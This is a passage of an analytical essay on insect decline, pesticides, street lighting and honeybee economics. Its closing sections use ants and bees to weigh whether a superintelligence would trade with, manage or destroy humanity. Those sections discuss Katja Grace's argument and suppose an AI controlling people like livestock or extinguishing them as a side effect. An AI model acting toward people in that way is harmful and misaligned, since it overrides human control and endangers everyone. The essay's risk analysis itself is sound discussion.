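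From 2020 to 2021, the catch fell by 42 percent at one reserve and rose by 51 percent at another. Some farmers had planted flower strips beside the traps after the first season, which changed the results at a few sites. With swings this large, a single year's catch is weak evidence of a decline or a recovery, and 2014 might have been just one bad year.

Grevé, Marx and colleagues (2024), in *Insect Decline*, also found no obvious link between the German decline and the weather. They found no obvious link with pesticides either. All of them worked for Bayer, which makes pesticides. They compared the catches with state-wide figures for 92 possible causes. With so many candidates and so few years, several would match the decline by chance, and state-wide figures could easily miss a real effect at a particular reserve.

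Weather clearly affects how many insects a trap catches, and it probably contributed to some of the low catches after 2005, but the evidence that it explains the whole decline is much weaker. Even if Müller's team were right, people might still be responsible, because the team regards climate change as a major cause of the unfavourable weather.

### How the first year changes the trend

Much of the disagreement about insect trends comes from comparing different periods. In a hypothetical reserve, a trap catches 10 grams of insects a day every year until 2004. The catch drops to 4 grams in 2005 and stays there until a good summer raises it to 9 in 2022. The table shows what researchers would report if they compared only the first and last years of their study.

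| First year | Change by 2016 | Average per year | Change by 2022 | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | −60% | −3.3% | −10% | −0.3% |
| 1999 | −60% | −5.2% | −10% | −0.5% |
| 2005 | 0 | 0 | +125% | +4.9% |

All six comparisons use data from the same trap. Researchers who began in 1999 and stopped in 2016 would report a steeper annual decline than those who began in 1989, although the total loss was identical. If they assumed the decline would continue at 5.2 percent a year, they would expect to lose 93 percent of the remaining insects in the next 50 years. But the catch had been level since 2005. Researchers who started that year would find no decline, or, if they continued until 2022, would report that insects had more than doubled.

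Fitting a line through every year's catch makes the result less sensitive to the first and last years, but the line still shows a sudden drop as a gradual one.

Real trends depend on the starting year too. When van Klink and colleagues repeated their analysis with progressively later starting dates, the decline of land insects in Europe got steeper, and was steepest with a 2005 start. In North America, the decline had disappeared by the 2000 starting date.

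Even an early start year can miss previous declines, because people had been changing the land for centuries before anyone put out a Malaise trap. *Are insects declining and at what rate?* cites a British entomologist who wrote that many moths and butterflies had become scarce after the 1850s, and another who described a dramatic fall in moths between 1940 and 1960. A survey that began in 1989 would have used what was left as its baseline.

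### Common species, butterflies and a mountain meadow

In 2023 van Klink and five co-authors examined 106 studies of land insects, 89 of them from their earlier collection. "Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss" reports an average decline in abundance of 1.49 percent a year, faster than the 2020 estimate. The number of species at a site fell by only about 0.3 percent a year, and the evidence for that decline was weaker.

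The species that were most common at the start declined most, by an average of 7.7 percent a year. A result like this can be an illusion, because some of the species that are most common in the first year will just be having a good year, and those will tend to decline even if nothing is wrong. Van Klink and colleagues corrected for this effect, called regression to the mean, and also tried ranking species by their average abundance over the whole survey. The most common species still declined most.

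The species that declined included the corn aphid, a farm pest, and beetles that eat pests. But the study has many of the same gaps as the older collection. Outside Europe and North America, it found no trend in abundance or in the number of species, probably because there was so little data.

Butterflies are easier to monitor because volunteers can identify many of them in flight. Collin Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid butterfly declines across the United States during the 21st century*, combined more than 76,000 surveys and found that the total number of butterflies fell by 22 percent between 2000 and 2020, or a little over 1 percent a year. Van Klink and colleagues had found no overall decline in North American land insects for that period. Both findings could be correct, since butterflies make up a small share of insects and are not very typical of them. *Insect Decline—A Forensic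 Issue?* cites, among the opposing findings, another team's report of no overall increase or decline in arthropods in the United States.

Some of the steepest losses come from studies of single sites. Keith Sockman, a biologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, counted flying insects in a high meadow in Colorado during 15 seasons between 2004 and 2024. *Even untouched ecosystems are losing insects at alarming rates* (Neyman, 2025) reports that the number fell by an average of 6.6 percent a year, or 72.4 percent over the 20 years. The meadow is far from farms and towns, and the decline was associated with warmer summers.

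Sockman's counts all come from one place, which avoids the main weakness of the Krefeld data but means they can't show what happened even in the next valley. The rate of decline may also depend partly on when the counts began. *Canada's Long Point Bird Observatory Has 60% Fewer Insects* (Science 2.0, 2026) reported that insects there declined by more than 60 percent in 50 years. A loss of 60 percent over that time is 1.8 percent a year, less than a third of the rate in Colorado.

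### What "insect apocalypse" overstates

The phrase "insect apocalypse" became popular after November 2018, when The New York Times Magazine ran an article headlined "The Insect Apocalypse Is Here". In October 2026, Thornton still wrote in *Insect declines threaten more than pollinators* of what some experts call an impending "insect apocalypse".

There is good evidence that the total weight of flying insects fell steeply in the reserves of western Germany between about 1989 and the mid-2010s. The figure of 76 percent is less certain because it depends heavily on the last few years of data. It is also well established that many butterflies, moths and other land insects have declined in Europe and North America, including some that used to be very common. But averages over many sites show much slower declines than those found in Krefeld or Colorado.

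The word "apocalypse" also implies a worldwide decline, which nobody has shown. Freshwater results differ between Europe and the United States, and most tropical insects have no long-term record. Even the best-known tropical case is disputed. Lister and Garcia (2018) reported that arthropods in Puerto Rico's Luquillo forest had declined as the climate warmed, but Willig and colleagues (2019) replied that populations there were not declining. Crocker (2026), in *Ecological dark matter*, writes that insect numbers are falling "wherever we look". That goes too far, because many individual sites have had increases, but Crocker is right that most insects live where nobody is monitoring them. Those insects could be doing better or worse than the ones in Germany.

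The word is most misleading about extinction. At 1.49 percent a year, land insects would take 46 years to fall by half and about 150 years to fall by 90 percent if the rate stayed the same, though the German catches give little reason to expect that. Losing half of all insects would do great harm to the animals that eat them and the plants that need them, but the outcome claim in the ant analogy is about disappearance, not decline. Some insect species are certainly at risk, and others have probably died out unnoticed, but a falling total in a trap can't show how many.

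## Farming, artificial light and climate as causes of insect decline

Researchers disagree about how fast insects are declining and how much of the German decline the weather explains, but they broadly agree that farming, climate change and artificial light all reduce insect numbers in at least some places. Each one's share of the decline is much harder to estimate, because they often affect the same insects at the same time.

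### What farming does to insects

Farming does much of its damage by replacing the plants that insects eat, and many insects can't switch to another plant. *Integrating multiple evidence streams to understand insect biodiversity change*, a 2025 review in *Science* by Cooke, Outhwaite and colleagues, cites an estimate that 27 percent of plant-eating insects in the tropics feed on a single plant species and 60 percent on a single plant family. Clearing a forest for one crop leaves most of these insects with nothing to eat.

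Weedkillers can starve insects by killing the plants they eat. Monarch butterfly caterpillars eat milkweed, which grows in and around fields of corn and soybeans. In the 1990s American farmers began planting crops engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so they could spray it over whole fields. Most monarch researchers now think this was a major cause of the butterfly's decline in that decade. The evidence for other insects is less consistent. *Indirect Effect of Pesticides on Insects and Other Arthropods* reports that some researchers blame weedkillers for a decline in ground beetles, which lost food and cover, but a study of 100 British cereal fields found no consistent trend in the beetles.

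When farmers merge small fields into larger ones, they remove the hedges and flowery strips between them. In a district of square fields, doubling the width of each field halves the total length of field edge. *Bumble Bee Probability of Occurrence Responds to Interactions Between Local and Landscape* cites studies that link declines in bees to the loss of flower-rich margins and to fewer kinds of crops.

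Fertiliser helps a few fast-growing plants crowd out the others, and an insect that depends on one of the crowded-out plants will disappear with it. The total weight of insects doesn't necessarily fall, and the Krefeld traps caught more in nutrient-rich grassland than in heaths and dunes. *Integrating expert opinion, spatial comparisons, and meta-analyses for the robust prediction* (Millard, 2026) used pooled studies, comparisons between sites and expert opinion to estimate how fertiliser affects insect numbers. The estimates from pooled studies and site comparisons were closer to each other than to the experts' opinion, which is a reason for caution where expert opinion is the only evidence.

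Insecticides reach many insects that don't eat crops. Since about 2004, American farmers have planted large amounts of corn and soybean seed coated with neonicotinoids, insecticides that the growing plant absorbs. Up to 85 percent of the coating can end up in the surrounding soil and water, where wild plants take it up. *Butterfly abundance declines over 20 years of systematic monitoring in Ohio, USA* reports that planting machines also spread contaminated dust around the farm. *Eastern North American Monarch Butterfly Conservation Needs and Opportunities* cites a 2020 study that found at least one insecticide in every milkweed sample from California's Central Valley, a farming region.

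### Butterflies and insecticides in the Midwest

*Insecticides, more than herbicides, land use, and climate, are associated with declines* (Van Deynze, Swinton and colleagues, 2024) directly compared several causes. It combined butterfly counts made by volunteers between 1998 and 2014 in 81 counties across five Midwestern states with data on land use, weather and six kinds of pest control. The pesticide data came from paid telephone interviews with farmers.

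The statistical model compares each county with itself in other years, so permanent differences between counties, such as soil type, can't explain the results. It also allows for changes that affected every county in the same year. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of neonicotinoid-coated seed was associated with 7 percent fewer butterfly species and 22 percent fewer monarchs.

The team also used the model to estimate what would have happened if farmers had kept their 1998 pest control methods. By 2014, the median county had 8 percent fewer butterflies and 33 percent fewer monarchs than in that scenario. But the actual counts showed a decline only in the number of species, not in total butterfly numbers, and none of the pesticide groups had a statistically significant link with the total. Van Deynze and colleagues suggest that favourable weather may have hidden the effect of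 the insecticides.

Land use barely changed in these counties during the study, because people had already converted most of the land by the early 1900s. The model can only detect the effects of things that changed, so the study doesn't show that land use matters little to butterflies, though the paper's title could give that impression. Weather had the largest effect on butterfly numbers from one year to the next, but it didn't cause a steady rise or fall.

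Laboratory tests don't fit the field results very well. Neonicotinoids are among the insecticides least poisonous to monarchs, and monarchs in the field probably encounter less than a lethal dose, although some experiments with field concentrations did kill them. The poison may build up because farmers plant coated seed every year, or it may weaken butterflies without killing them. Something else that changed along with the seed may have been responsible instead. The survey firm stopped collecting data on coated seed after 2014, so researchers can't check whether the pattern continued.

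### Farmland without shade

Insects depend on their surroundings to control their body temperature, and on hot days many move into the shade. Farmers who remove trees and hedges take away that shade, so the same warming can do more harm on a farm than in a forest. Tropical insects may be especially vulnerable because they are used to steady temperatures.

In 2022 Charlotte Outhwaite, Peter McCann and Tim Newbold tested this worldwide in a study for *Nature*. They used about 750,000 records of nearly 20,000 insect species from 6,000 sites. McCann (2023), in *Agriculture and climate change driving worldwide insect declines*, explains that they measured warming relative to how much the temperature at each site used to vary. In simplified form, the measure is

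(recent average − earlier average) / usual variation.

If two places both warm by half a degree, a tropical site where the temperature usually varies by a quarter of a degree scores 2, while a temperate site where it varies by a whole degree scores 0.5.

Insect numbers were lowest on intensive farmland that had warmed substantially. The table compares farmland in warmed areas with natural habitat with little or no warming.

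| Farmland in warmed areas | Fewer insects | Fewer species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-intensity | 49% | 29% |
| Low-intensity, 25% natural habitat nearby | 63% | 61% |
| Low-intensity, 75% natural habitat nearby | 7% | 5% |

Low-intensity farms generally had smaller insect losses than high-intensity ones. The 63 percent figure applies only to low-intensity farms with little natural habitat left around them. On high-intensity farms, nearby natural habitat made no clear difference.

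The 49 percent is a difference between places, though the university's press release, *Warming climate and agriculture halve insect populations in some areas* (2022), makes it sound like a fall over time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at climate, agriculture and insect populations*, the ecologist Tom Oliver pointed out that 99.7 percent of the locations had data from only one or two years. Sites sampled more recently tend to be warmer, but farming has also had longer to harm their insects, so the effects of warming and farming are hard to separate. Farmers also choose which land to plough, and that land may have had different insects to begin with.

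The study has other weaknesses that could lead it to understate the losses. Most of its data dates from around 2005, when much of the "natural" habitat had already deteriorated, and it didn't account for pollution.

The combined effect of farming and heat may not occur everywhere. *Relationship of insect biomass and richness with land use* reports that arable fields had the fewest kinds of insect, but there was no significant evidence that local temperature changed the effect of land use.

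### Drought and bad timing

Drought can kill insects directly or dry out their food plants. Most populations seem able to recover from a single bad year. *The agro-enabled urban revolution, pesticides, politics, and popular culture* summarises a study of 42 years of data from cereal fields in southern England, in which 11 of 26 invertebrate groups responded to unusually hot, cold, wet or dry years, but most groups returned to their long-term trend within a year. Recovery also depends on the landscape. Oliver's example was butterflies, whose recovery from an extreme drought depends on how fragmented their habitat is. Droughts could therefore do lasting damage if they come too often, or if farming has cut off the places that survivors would spread from.

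Warming can also disrupt the timing of an insect's life cycle. A caterpillar that hatches before its food plant has leaves may starve. According to Cooke and colleagues, insects in temperate regions now complete their life cycles faster, and some attempt an extra generation that often fails before winter. These changes could plausibly harm insects even where the heat itself doesn't, but it is unclear how much of any national decline they explain.

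### Caterpillars under street lamps

Artificial light attracts flying insects, and about a third of those it attracts die, according to *Light-emitting diode street lights reduce last-ditch evasive manoeuvres by moths*. The same paper reports that moths under LED street lamps are less likely to dive away from an approaching bat. But the number of moths around a lamp doesn't show whether the overall population has fallen, since the lamp may have drawn them from the surrounding area.

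In *Street lighting has detrimental impacts on local insect populations* (2021), Boyes, Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by counting caterpillars, which mostly stay near where they hatched. They looked for hedges and grass verges in southern England with one stretch lit by street lamps and a similar, dark stretch at least 60 metres away. They checked more than 500 places on Google Street View, visited 153 and chose 27.

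The researchers beat the hedges by day to dislodge caterpillars and swept nets through the grass at night. They found 47 percent fewer caterpillars in lit hedges than in dark ones, and 33 percent fewer in lit grass. White LEDs reduced caterpillar numbers in hedges by 52 percent, compared with 41 percent for the older yellow sodium lamps. In grass, the reduction was 43 percent under LEDs, while the effect of sodium lamps was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

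Pairing the sites removes many differences in soil, plants and weather, but the researchers didn't choose where the lamps went. Councils often put them at junctions, so the lit stretches may have had a little more noise and exhaust. Boyes and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain such large differences.

The researchers also ran an experiment in field margins that had never had street lighting. They set up lamps before sunset and, an hour or two after dusk, swept the grass for caterpillars that had climbed up to feed. They caught fewer under LEDs than in the dark, but found no clear effect of sodium lamps. Junctions can't explain this result, because the researchers chose where to put the lamps. But the experiment shows only that light interrupts feeding for an evening, and doesn't show that it reduces the population. The lamps were also more than ten times as bright as the street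 lighting on the grass verges.

Boyes and colleagues suspect that moths lay fewer eggs in lit places, which would help explain the low caterpillar numbers by the road. Interrupted feeding may not be the main reason, because caterpillars in lit areas were generally heavier than those in the dark. Attraction to the lamps may not be the main reason either. There were fewer caterpillars near LEDs than near sodium lamps, although a pooled analysis they cite found that LEDs attracted about as many moths, or slightly fewer.

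Street lamps directly light only about 1.1 percent of the region's land, not counting roads and built-up surfaces. If caterpillar numbers fell by 47 percent on all of it and nowhere else, the region would lose about

0.011 × 0.47 ≈ 0.5 percent

of its caterpillars. The share would be higher if caterpillars are concentrated in lit places, or if lamps harm moths beyond the area they light, though the study found no sign of the latter. Boyes and colleagues concluded that street lamps had probably contributed little to the national decline in moths so far.

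### Which cause matters most

Nobody has a reliable worldwide ranking of these causes. Experiments can show that a cause has an effect, but most are small and short. Comparisons between sites cover larger areas, but farms that use the most fertiliser often also use the most pesticide and have the fewest hedges, so the effects are hard to separate. Repeated counts show whether insects have declined, but they rarely identify the cause.

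*A Multithreat Meta-Analytic Database for Understanding Insect Biodiversity Change* (Millard, Skinner et al., 2025) compiles 6,308 estimates of how human activities affect insects, from 317 studies, but still describes the relative importance of the threats as unclear. The database also can't measure how threats combine. Suppose intensive farming alone removes 20 percent of insects and warming alone removes 10 percent. If they acted independently, 72 percent would remain (0.8 × 0.9). If only 51 percent remain, the extra loss comes from their interaction, and there is no correct way to divide it between farming and warming.

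In *Meta-synthesis reveals interconnections among apparent drivers of insect biodiversity loss*, Halsch, Elphick and colleagues (2025) mapped the causes of insect decline proposed in 175 reviews and similar articles. Intensive farming was the root cause proposed most often. They warned against treating this as a measure of importance, because researchers write most about what they study most. Nearly half the proposed causes that concerned a particular group of insects were about honeybees and bumblebees.

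Still, the evidence supports a rough ranking of these causes. *Evidence and Uncertainty in the Future Pathways of Insects Under Global Change* (Bahlai, Perry and colleagues) names climate and land use as the likely main causes over large areas. Farming has probably done more damage than climate change so far, because people had cleared so much land before most of the warming. *Invertebrate biodiversity continues to decline in cropland* (Mancini, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) reports that declines in Great Britain between 1990 and 2019 were strongest where crops covered more than half the land. Climate change could overtake farming as warming continues. Street lighting is a much smaller cause than either, although it can greatly affect the moths in a particular hedge.

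### Harm meant for other insects

Almost all of this harm to insects is incidental, like the flooding of the anthill in the analogy. Councils put up lamps so that people can see the road, farmers remove hedges to make room for crops and machinery, and power stations burn coal to generate electricity.

Unlike the other causes, insecticides are meant to kill insects, but most of the species they harm are not the intended targets. In the Midwest the targets include soybean aphids and corn rootworms. No butterfly there feeds on corn, and only two butterfly species are known to feed on soybean. Many farmers also plant insecticide-coated seed every year, whether or not the pests turn up.

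Insecticides can also harm animals that help farmers by eating pests. According to *Biopesticides vs conventional synthetic pesticides*, the insecticide endosulfan reduced spiders by 86 percent, lacewings by 71 percent and green ants by 70 percent in a mango field infested with sap-sucking hoppers. Neem oil, a plant extract, did less damage, reducing the ants by 25 percent.

More precise pest control can spare other insects even if farmers care no more about them than before. Some corn is genetically engineered to make an insecticide, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The protein mainly affects insects that eat the plant. Van Deynze and colleagues found no sign that this corn harmed butterflies the way neonicotinoid-coated seed appeared to.

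### How ants may differ

Findings about flying insects don't necessarily apply to ants. The 2022 global study included ants, but *What is the link between climate change and insect biodiversity loss?* (Newbold and Outhwaite, 2022) gives only combined results for all insects.

Ants that can shelter in cool soil may cope well with moderate warming. But ploughing is probably worse for them than for many flying insects, because it can destroy a nest that took years to build, and the workers can't fly to the nearest hedge. Tree-nesting ants can't retreat into cool soil, and they have nowhere to nest once a farmer has cleared the trees.

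## Honeybees and wild pollinators

Some farmers whose methods harm wild insects also pay to have honeybees brought to their crops. The western honeybee, *Apis mellifera*, makes honey and wax and pollinates many of the plants people eat, so its keepers have reasons to look after it that don't apply to most ants. People keep almost none of the about 20,000 other species of bee.

### Why the world total rose and the American one fell

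The number of managed honeybee colonies worldwide rose from 49.2 million in 1961 to 101.7 million in 2024, an average of 1.2 percent a year, according to United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization figures used in *Temperature Anomalies and Structural Change in Global and Mediterranean Apiculture Systems* (Özgül, İvgin Tunca and Özmen Özbakır, 2026). The figures count colonies that governments registered, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. Turkey went from about 1.5 million colonies to nearly 9 million, which accounts for roughly a seventh of the world's increase.

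The number of hives in a country can change quickly. Eurostat's *Bee-utiful growth* (2026) reports 9.4 million hives on EU farms in 2023, 16 percent more than in 2020. Over those three years, the number rose by 79 percent in Italy and fell by 34 percent in Hungary.

The United States had about 6 million honeybee colonies in 1947 and about 2.5 million in the early 2000s. The starting date makes the fall look worse than it was. According to Scientific Beekeeping, a beekeeper's website, American hive numbers peaked near the end of the Second World War, when sugar was scarce, honey was expensive and the government was urging farmers to keep bees. Honey and bees both lost value once sugar was plentiful again.

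The end of the sugar shortage can't explain the whole decline, because the country still had about 5.5 million colonies in the mid-1960s. Honey prices stayed low for long periods, and two parasitic mites arrived in the 1980s. Meanwhile, honey production moved abroad. Europe and North America made about two thirds of the world's honey in the early 1960s, but by the mid-2010s China and Turkey together made a third of it. Colony numbers grew in Asia, Africa and South America, which more than made up for the American losses.

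### Losing half the colonies every year

American beekeepers lose a large share of their colonies every year. In a survey of 2,453 beekeepers, Auburn University (2025) estimated that 55.6 percent of colonies died in 2024-25, the highest rate since the survey began in 2010. State averages ranged from 34.3 to 90.5 percent. The survey covered only about 8.4 percent of the country's honey-producing colonies, but a survey by the research group Project Apis m. produced a similar figure. Agri-Pulse reported that the more than 840 beekeepers in that second survey had lost an estimated 1.6 million colonies between June 2024 and March 2025. Commercial beekeepers, those with over 500 colonies, lost 62 percent of their colonies on average.

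Government scientists blamed viruses spread by *Varroa destructor*, one of the two mites. Specialty Crop Grower's *Honey Bee Losses on the Rise* reported that virtually all the mites the scientists collected from collapsed colonies showed signs of resistance to amitraz, a pesticide many beekeepers rely on. It is unclear how much the resistance contributed to the losses.

Beekeepers replace dead colonies mainly by splitting live ones. According to the agricultural economics magazine Choices, the beekeeper moves about half the bees and brood from a healthy hive into an empty one and adds a mated queen, bought for about $18. The job takes an experienced person 20 minutes, and six weeks later both hives are at full strength.

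If a share *d* of the colonies dies and the beekeeper then splits every survivor *k* times in succession, the number of colonies for every one at the start is

(1 − *d*) × 2^*k*.

One round of splitting can therefore make up for a loss of up to 50 percent, two rounds for 75 percent and three for 87.5 percent. The table starts with 100 colonies.

| Colonies lost | Survivors | New colonies needed per survivor | Rounds of splitting | Weeks |
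| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% (normal before 2006) | 85 | 0.2 | 1 | 6 |
| 30% (average winter, 2006 to 2019) | 70 | 0.4 | 1 | 6 |
| 55.6% (all of 2024-25) | 44.4 | 1.3 | 2 | 12 |
| 90.5% (worst state, 2024-25) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4 | 24 |

This assumes that all the deaths come before the splitting and that every split succeeds. Beekeepers lose some of the new colonies too, and one who has lost nine tenths of a business will probably buy bees instead of waiting 24 weeks.

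USAFacts' *How much have US bee populations fallen, and why?* reports that the United States lost 11.4 million colonies between January 2015 and June 2022. That is about 1.5 million a year, and over four times as many as the country had at any one time. Yet it still had 2.67 million in 2022, and the total had been roughly stable since 2008. These figures fit the formula for ant colonies, *N* × (1 + *b* − *d*), if beekeepers raise the founding rate *b* whenever the death rate *d* goes up, as they do.

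Beekeepers replace dead colonies by splitting surviving hives because it is profitable. Queens for 1.6 million replacement colonies would cost about $29 million at $18 each, and splitting the hives would take roughly 530,000 hours. Beekeepers also lose income while the new colonies grow. The timing is especially bad for those who rent hives to almond growers, because almonds bloom in February and March, just after the winter deaths. Many beekeepers therefore split some hives the summer before. If the losses ever cost more than the bees could earn back, the number of colonies would fall even though beekeepers could still replace them by splitting hives.

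No one supplies unmanaged honeybee colonies with new queens or treats them for mites. The economists in Choices note that pests and diseases have periodically devastated America's feral colonies, which descend from escaped swarms. Elsewhere the species does well without help. *Honey bees are surprisingly abundant, research shows* puts the number of managed western honeybee colonies at roughly 100 million and reports that most of the species' colonies are wild. The honeybee's usefulness to people explains the growth in managed hives, but the species would probably be very common without it.

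### Bees that nobody keeps

Ritchie, in *Are bees booming or dying off?*, points out that using hive numbers to show that bees are flourishing is like using the number of farmed chickens to show that birds are. She thinks it reasonable to conclude that wild bees are declining, though the worldwide data are poor. One analysis she cites found that about 25 percent fewer bee species appeared in the world's records each year between 2006 and 2015 than in the 1990s, although the number of records had grown. The drop could partly reflect a larger share of records from casual observers, who tend to report common species.

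The best recent evidence for North America is *Elevated extinction risk in over one-fifth of native North American pollinators* (Cornelisse, Inouye and colleagues, 2025), which assessed nearly 1,600 species, including bees, butterflies, moths, beetles, bats and hummingbirds. According to the Florida Museum, 22.6 percent of the species were at elevated risk of extinction, as were 34.7 percent of the native bees. All three pollinating bat species were at risk, but none of the hummingbirds were. CFJC Today's *‘Sobering statistic:’ One-fifth of pollinators in North America at extinction risk* (2025) reported that 22.5 percent of the species assessed in the United States were at risk, compared with a little over 10 percent in Canada.

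In Europe, the IUCN's 2025 update of its regional Red List classed at least 172 of 1,928 wild bee species (9 percent) as threatened. The previous list, in 2014, had 77. Much of the increase may come from new knowledge, since the 2014 assessors left more than half the species unclassified for lack of data. The European and American percentages aren't comparable because the two assessments used different criteria, and neither is a forecast of how many species will disappear.

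Ritchie notes that wild bees deliver more pollination per visit than honeybees do for many crops. A beekeeper can charge rent for a hive, but a farmer pays no one when wild bees from a hedge pollinate his squash, and a neighbour who removes the hedge owes no one compensation. Useful insects without an owner have to depend on luck or on legal protection, which red wood ants have in Germany.

### How hives can harm wild bees

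A full-strength honeybee colony has 25,000 to 40,000 workers, so a beekeeper who puts 100 hives beside a meadow adds 2.5 to 4 million bees. They take nectar and pollen that wild bees would otherwise collect. Infected honeybees can also leave viruses and parasites on flowers, where other insects pick them up, and beekeepers who truck their hives can spread the infection to new places.

Among the work Ritchie cites, MacInnis and colleagues (2023) linked larger numbers of honeybees in a city with a decline in wild bee species, and Davis and colleagues (2025) found that wild bees visited a narrower range of flowers where honeybees were present. These results are suggestive, but the places and times they compare may differ in other ways. Wild bees that switch flowers may also be coping well. The most convincing test would be to add hives to some randomly chosen sites and compare the number of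 wild bee offspring there with the number at the other sites.

In southern China, managed honeybee colonies have multiplied in the past 20 years. *Investigation and Study on the Biology and Morphology of Apis florea* reports that two wild honeybee species there use mostly the same flowers as the managed bees and mate at the same time of year. The wild bees' forewings changed shape between 2012 and 2023, and the researchers thought crowding by managed bees might be the cause. Specimens from only those two years are weak evidence for that, and the researchers didn't consider either species to be in great danger.

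Honeybees are probably a minor threat to wild pollinators across a whole continent. The leading threats in the North American assessment were climate change, agriculture, habitat loss and urban development. But on islands, in small reserves and in places where the honeybee isn't native, a few hundred hives could do considerable harm.

### "We don't trade with ants"

Some people suggest that a superintelligence would trade with us instead of killing us, because we could be useful to it. Others reply that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, discusses this reply in the essay *We don't trade with ants*.

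Grace (2023) thinks the usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants, that ants have nothing we want and we could take it if they did, is broadly wrong. Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels for cables, carry glue into cracks, look for smoke inside walls and chase other insects off crops. People can't get this work by force, because killing the ants and taking their dirt doesn't clean a pipe.

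She also estimates what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs

1,000,000 × 2 mg = 2 kg

of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises this to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging for themselves. For the work, she supposes that a colony of meat ants strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and they leave out what the customers would think, but the price could be several times higher and the ants would still be cheap.

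Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a bargain. An AI could talk to us, which would remove the main obstacle. It wouldn't need to share its most advanced ideas for both sides to gain. For example, people and ants would both benefit if we could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left now.

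She admits the comparison is less favourable to people in another respect. Ants can do many things we can't, while an AI might eventually do everything we can, and at that point we would be less useful to it than ants could be to us. She doesn't expect this to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and thinks people might stay useful in various niches for a while.

The argument persuasively explains why nobody hires ants, but it is a weaker reason to expect trade with an AI, because being able to talk also makes it possible to give orders. Slavery existed even though people could talk to one another. Another of Grace's examples of a useful message to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you", which is closer to an order to leave than to a trade.

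### Managed, not paid

The usual reply to Grace is that people don't trade with bees either, although bees are extremely useful. Beekeepers breed them for traits that suit their own purposes, sometimes by artificial insemination. They calm the bees with smoke, truck them across the country, and replace queens that lay fewer eggs. They also take the bees' honey and often leave sugar syrup in its place.

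In return, the bees get a dry box, food in bad months and treatment for mites. A colony that dislikes its hive sometimes leaves. But the beekeeper decides what to provide, and would provide less if the bees could get by on less. The growth from 49 million to 102 million colonies doesn't show that a colony is better off in a hive than in a hollow tree.

Bees show that the stronger party can get a great deal of work out of the weaker one without negotiating, as long as it can predict what the weaker one will do. They don't refute Grace entirely, since we can't negotiate with them any more than with ants. Farmers have also used ants against crop pests since about the year 400, an example on Grace's own list. An AI that understood people well might manage them in a similar way, even if it could also talk to them.

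How long a useful species stays numerous depends on what else could serve the same purpose. Beekeepers in Japan and South Korea used to keep mostly the native eastern honeybee, *Apis cerana*, but have largely replaced it with the western honeybee, which produces more honey. The eastern honeybee did not go extinct as a result, and it still lives wild in Japan.

American honeybees now depend heavily on one crop. California had 90,000 acres of almonds in 1950 and over a million in 2018, and growers rent about two colonies per acre. Beekeepers ship about 2 million colonies there each year (Fortune, 2024). Pollination brought in 11 percent of beekeepers' revenue in 1988 and 41 percent in 2016, most of it from almonds.

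Some growers have begun planting self-fertile almond trees, which need fewer bees. If the whole crop changed over and growers rented half as many hives, beekeepers would have about a million colonies with no almonds to pollinate. If they stopped splitting hives to replace losses and 30 percent of those colonies died each year, half would be gone in two years without anyone killing them.

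## Whether humanity corresponds to a colony, a species or all ants

The table compares the main cases in the insect record by what people wanted, what they destroyed, and what happened to the species and the wider group.

| Case | What people wanted | What they destroyed | The species | The wider group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydroelectric dams | Electricity | Nests on roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of ice-free land | Some specialists missing from islands, no recorded extinctions | Loss too small to measure |
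| US fire ant campaigns | No more fire ants | Fire ants, native ants, birds and fish on treated land | Spread to more than 367 million acres | Native competitors lost ground |
| Argentine ants | Goods from abroad | Native ants' territory, by bringing in a competitor | Spread to new continents | Native ants retreated in some places |
| Fiji's endemic ants | Farmland and goods from abroad | Forest | 79 percent of species in decline | Introduced and widespread ants expanded |
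| Red wood ants | Building land, but also help against forest pests | Some mounds, though people moved others | Down in some places, unclear overall | Most other ants have very little protection |
| Rocky Mountain locust | Farmland | Probably its refuge valleys | Extinct | Grasshoppers still common |
| Flying insects in German reserves | Mostly food and energy, if farming and climate change are to blame | About three quarters of the catch by weight | Unknown | Slower declines elsewhere, no reliable world trend |
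| Western honeybee | Honey, wax and pollination | Little, since beekeepers replace colonies that die | Twice as many managed colonies as in 1961 | Over a third of assessed native North American bees at risk |

How people felt about these insects was a poor predictor of what happened to them. Governments spent public money trying to kill two of them, the fire ant and the locust. The fire ant spread anyway, and the locust died out, but probably not because of the bounties paid for killing it.

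No wider group disappeared in any of these cases, and as far as anyone knows, only one species went extinct. One in eight isn't a reliable extinction rate, because the table includes only insects that someone found interesting enough to study. It can't include an ant species that died out before anyone collected it.

### If humanity is one colony

Tegmark and Hawking both compared humanity to the ants in a single nest. A flood would kill all the ants in that nest except any that float away. The equivalent loss would be worse for humans than for ants, because queens from neighbouring colonies can replace a drowned nest, but if the nest represents all of humanity, there are no other people to replace us.

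Comparing humanity to a single colony assumes that the superintelligence's project will be big enough to cover the Earth. An anthill takes up a few square metres, so a reservoir that reaches it will cover all of it. People live on every continent, and no ordinary building project could reach them all. A superintelligence's project might be that big, but that needs a separate argument.

People also don't depend on one another the way ants in a colony do. Workers that outlive their only queen can't rebuild the colony. But in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation research institute, estimates that a few thousand human survivors could eventually revive the species. If it takes 5,000, the world's 8.2 billion people make up about 1.6 million such groups.

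A nest therefore corresponds more closely to one town or country. The dam story then describes a catastrophe short of extinction, in which people in the way lose everything while people elsewhere survive, much as ants did around Balbina.

### If humanity is one species

Humanity is a species, so an ant species is the most natural comparison. But ant species have had such different fates that an average would mean little, and which species we resemble matters more.

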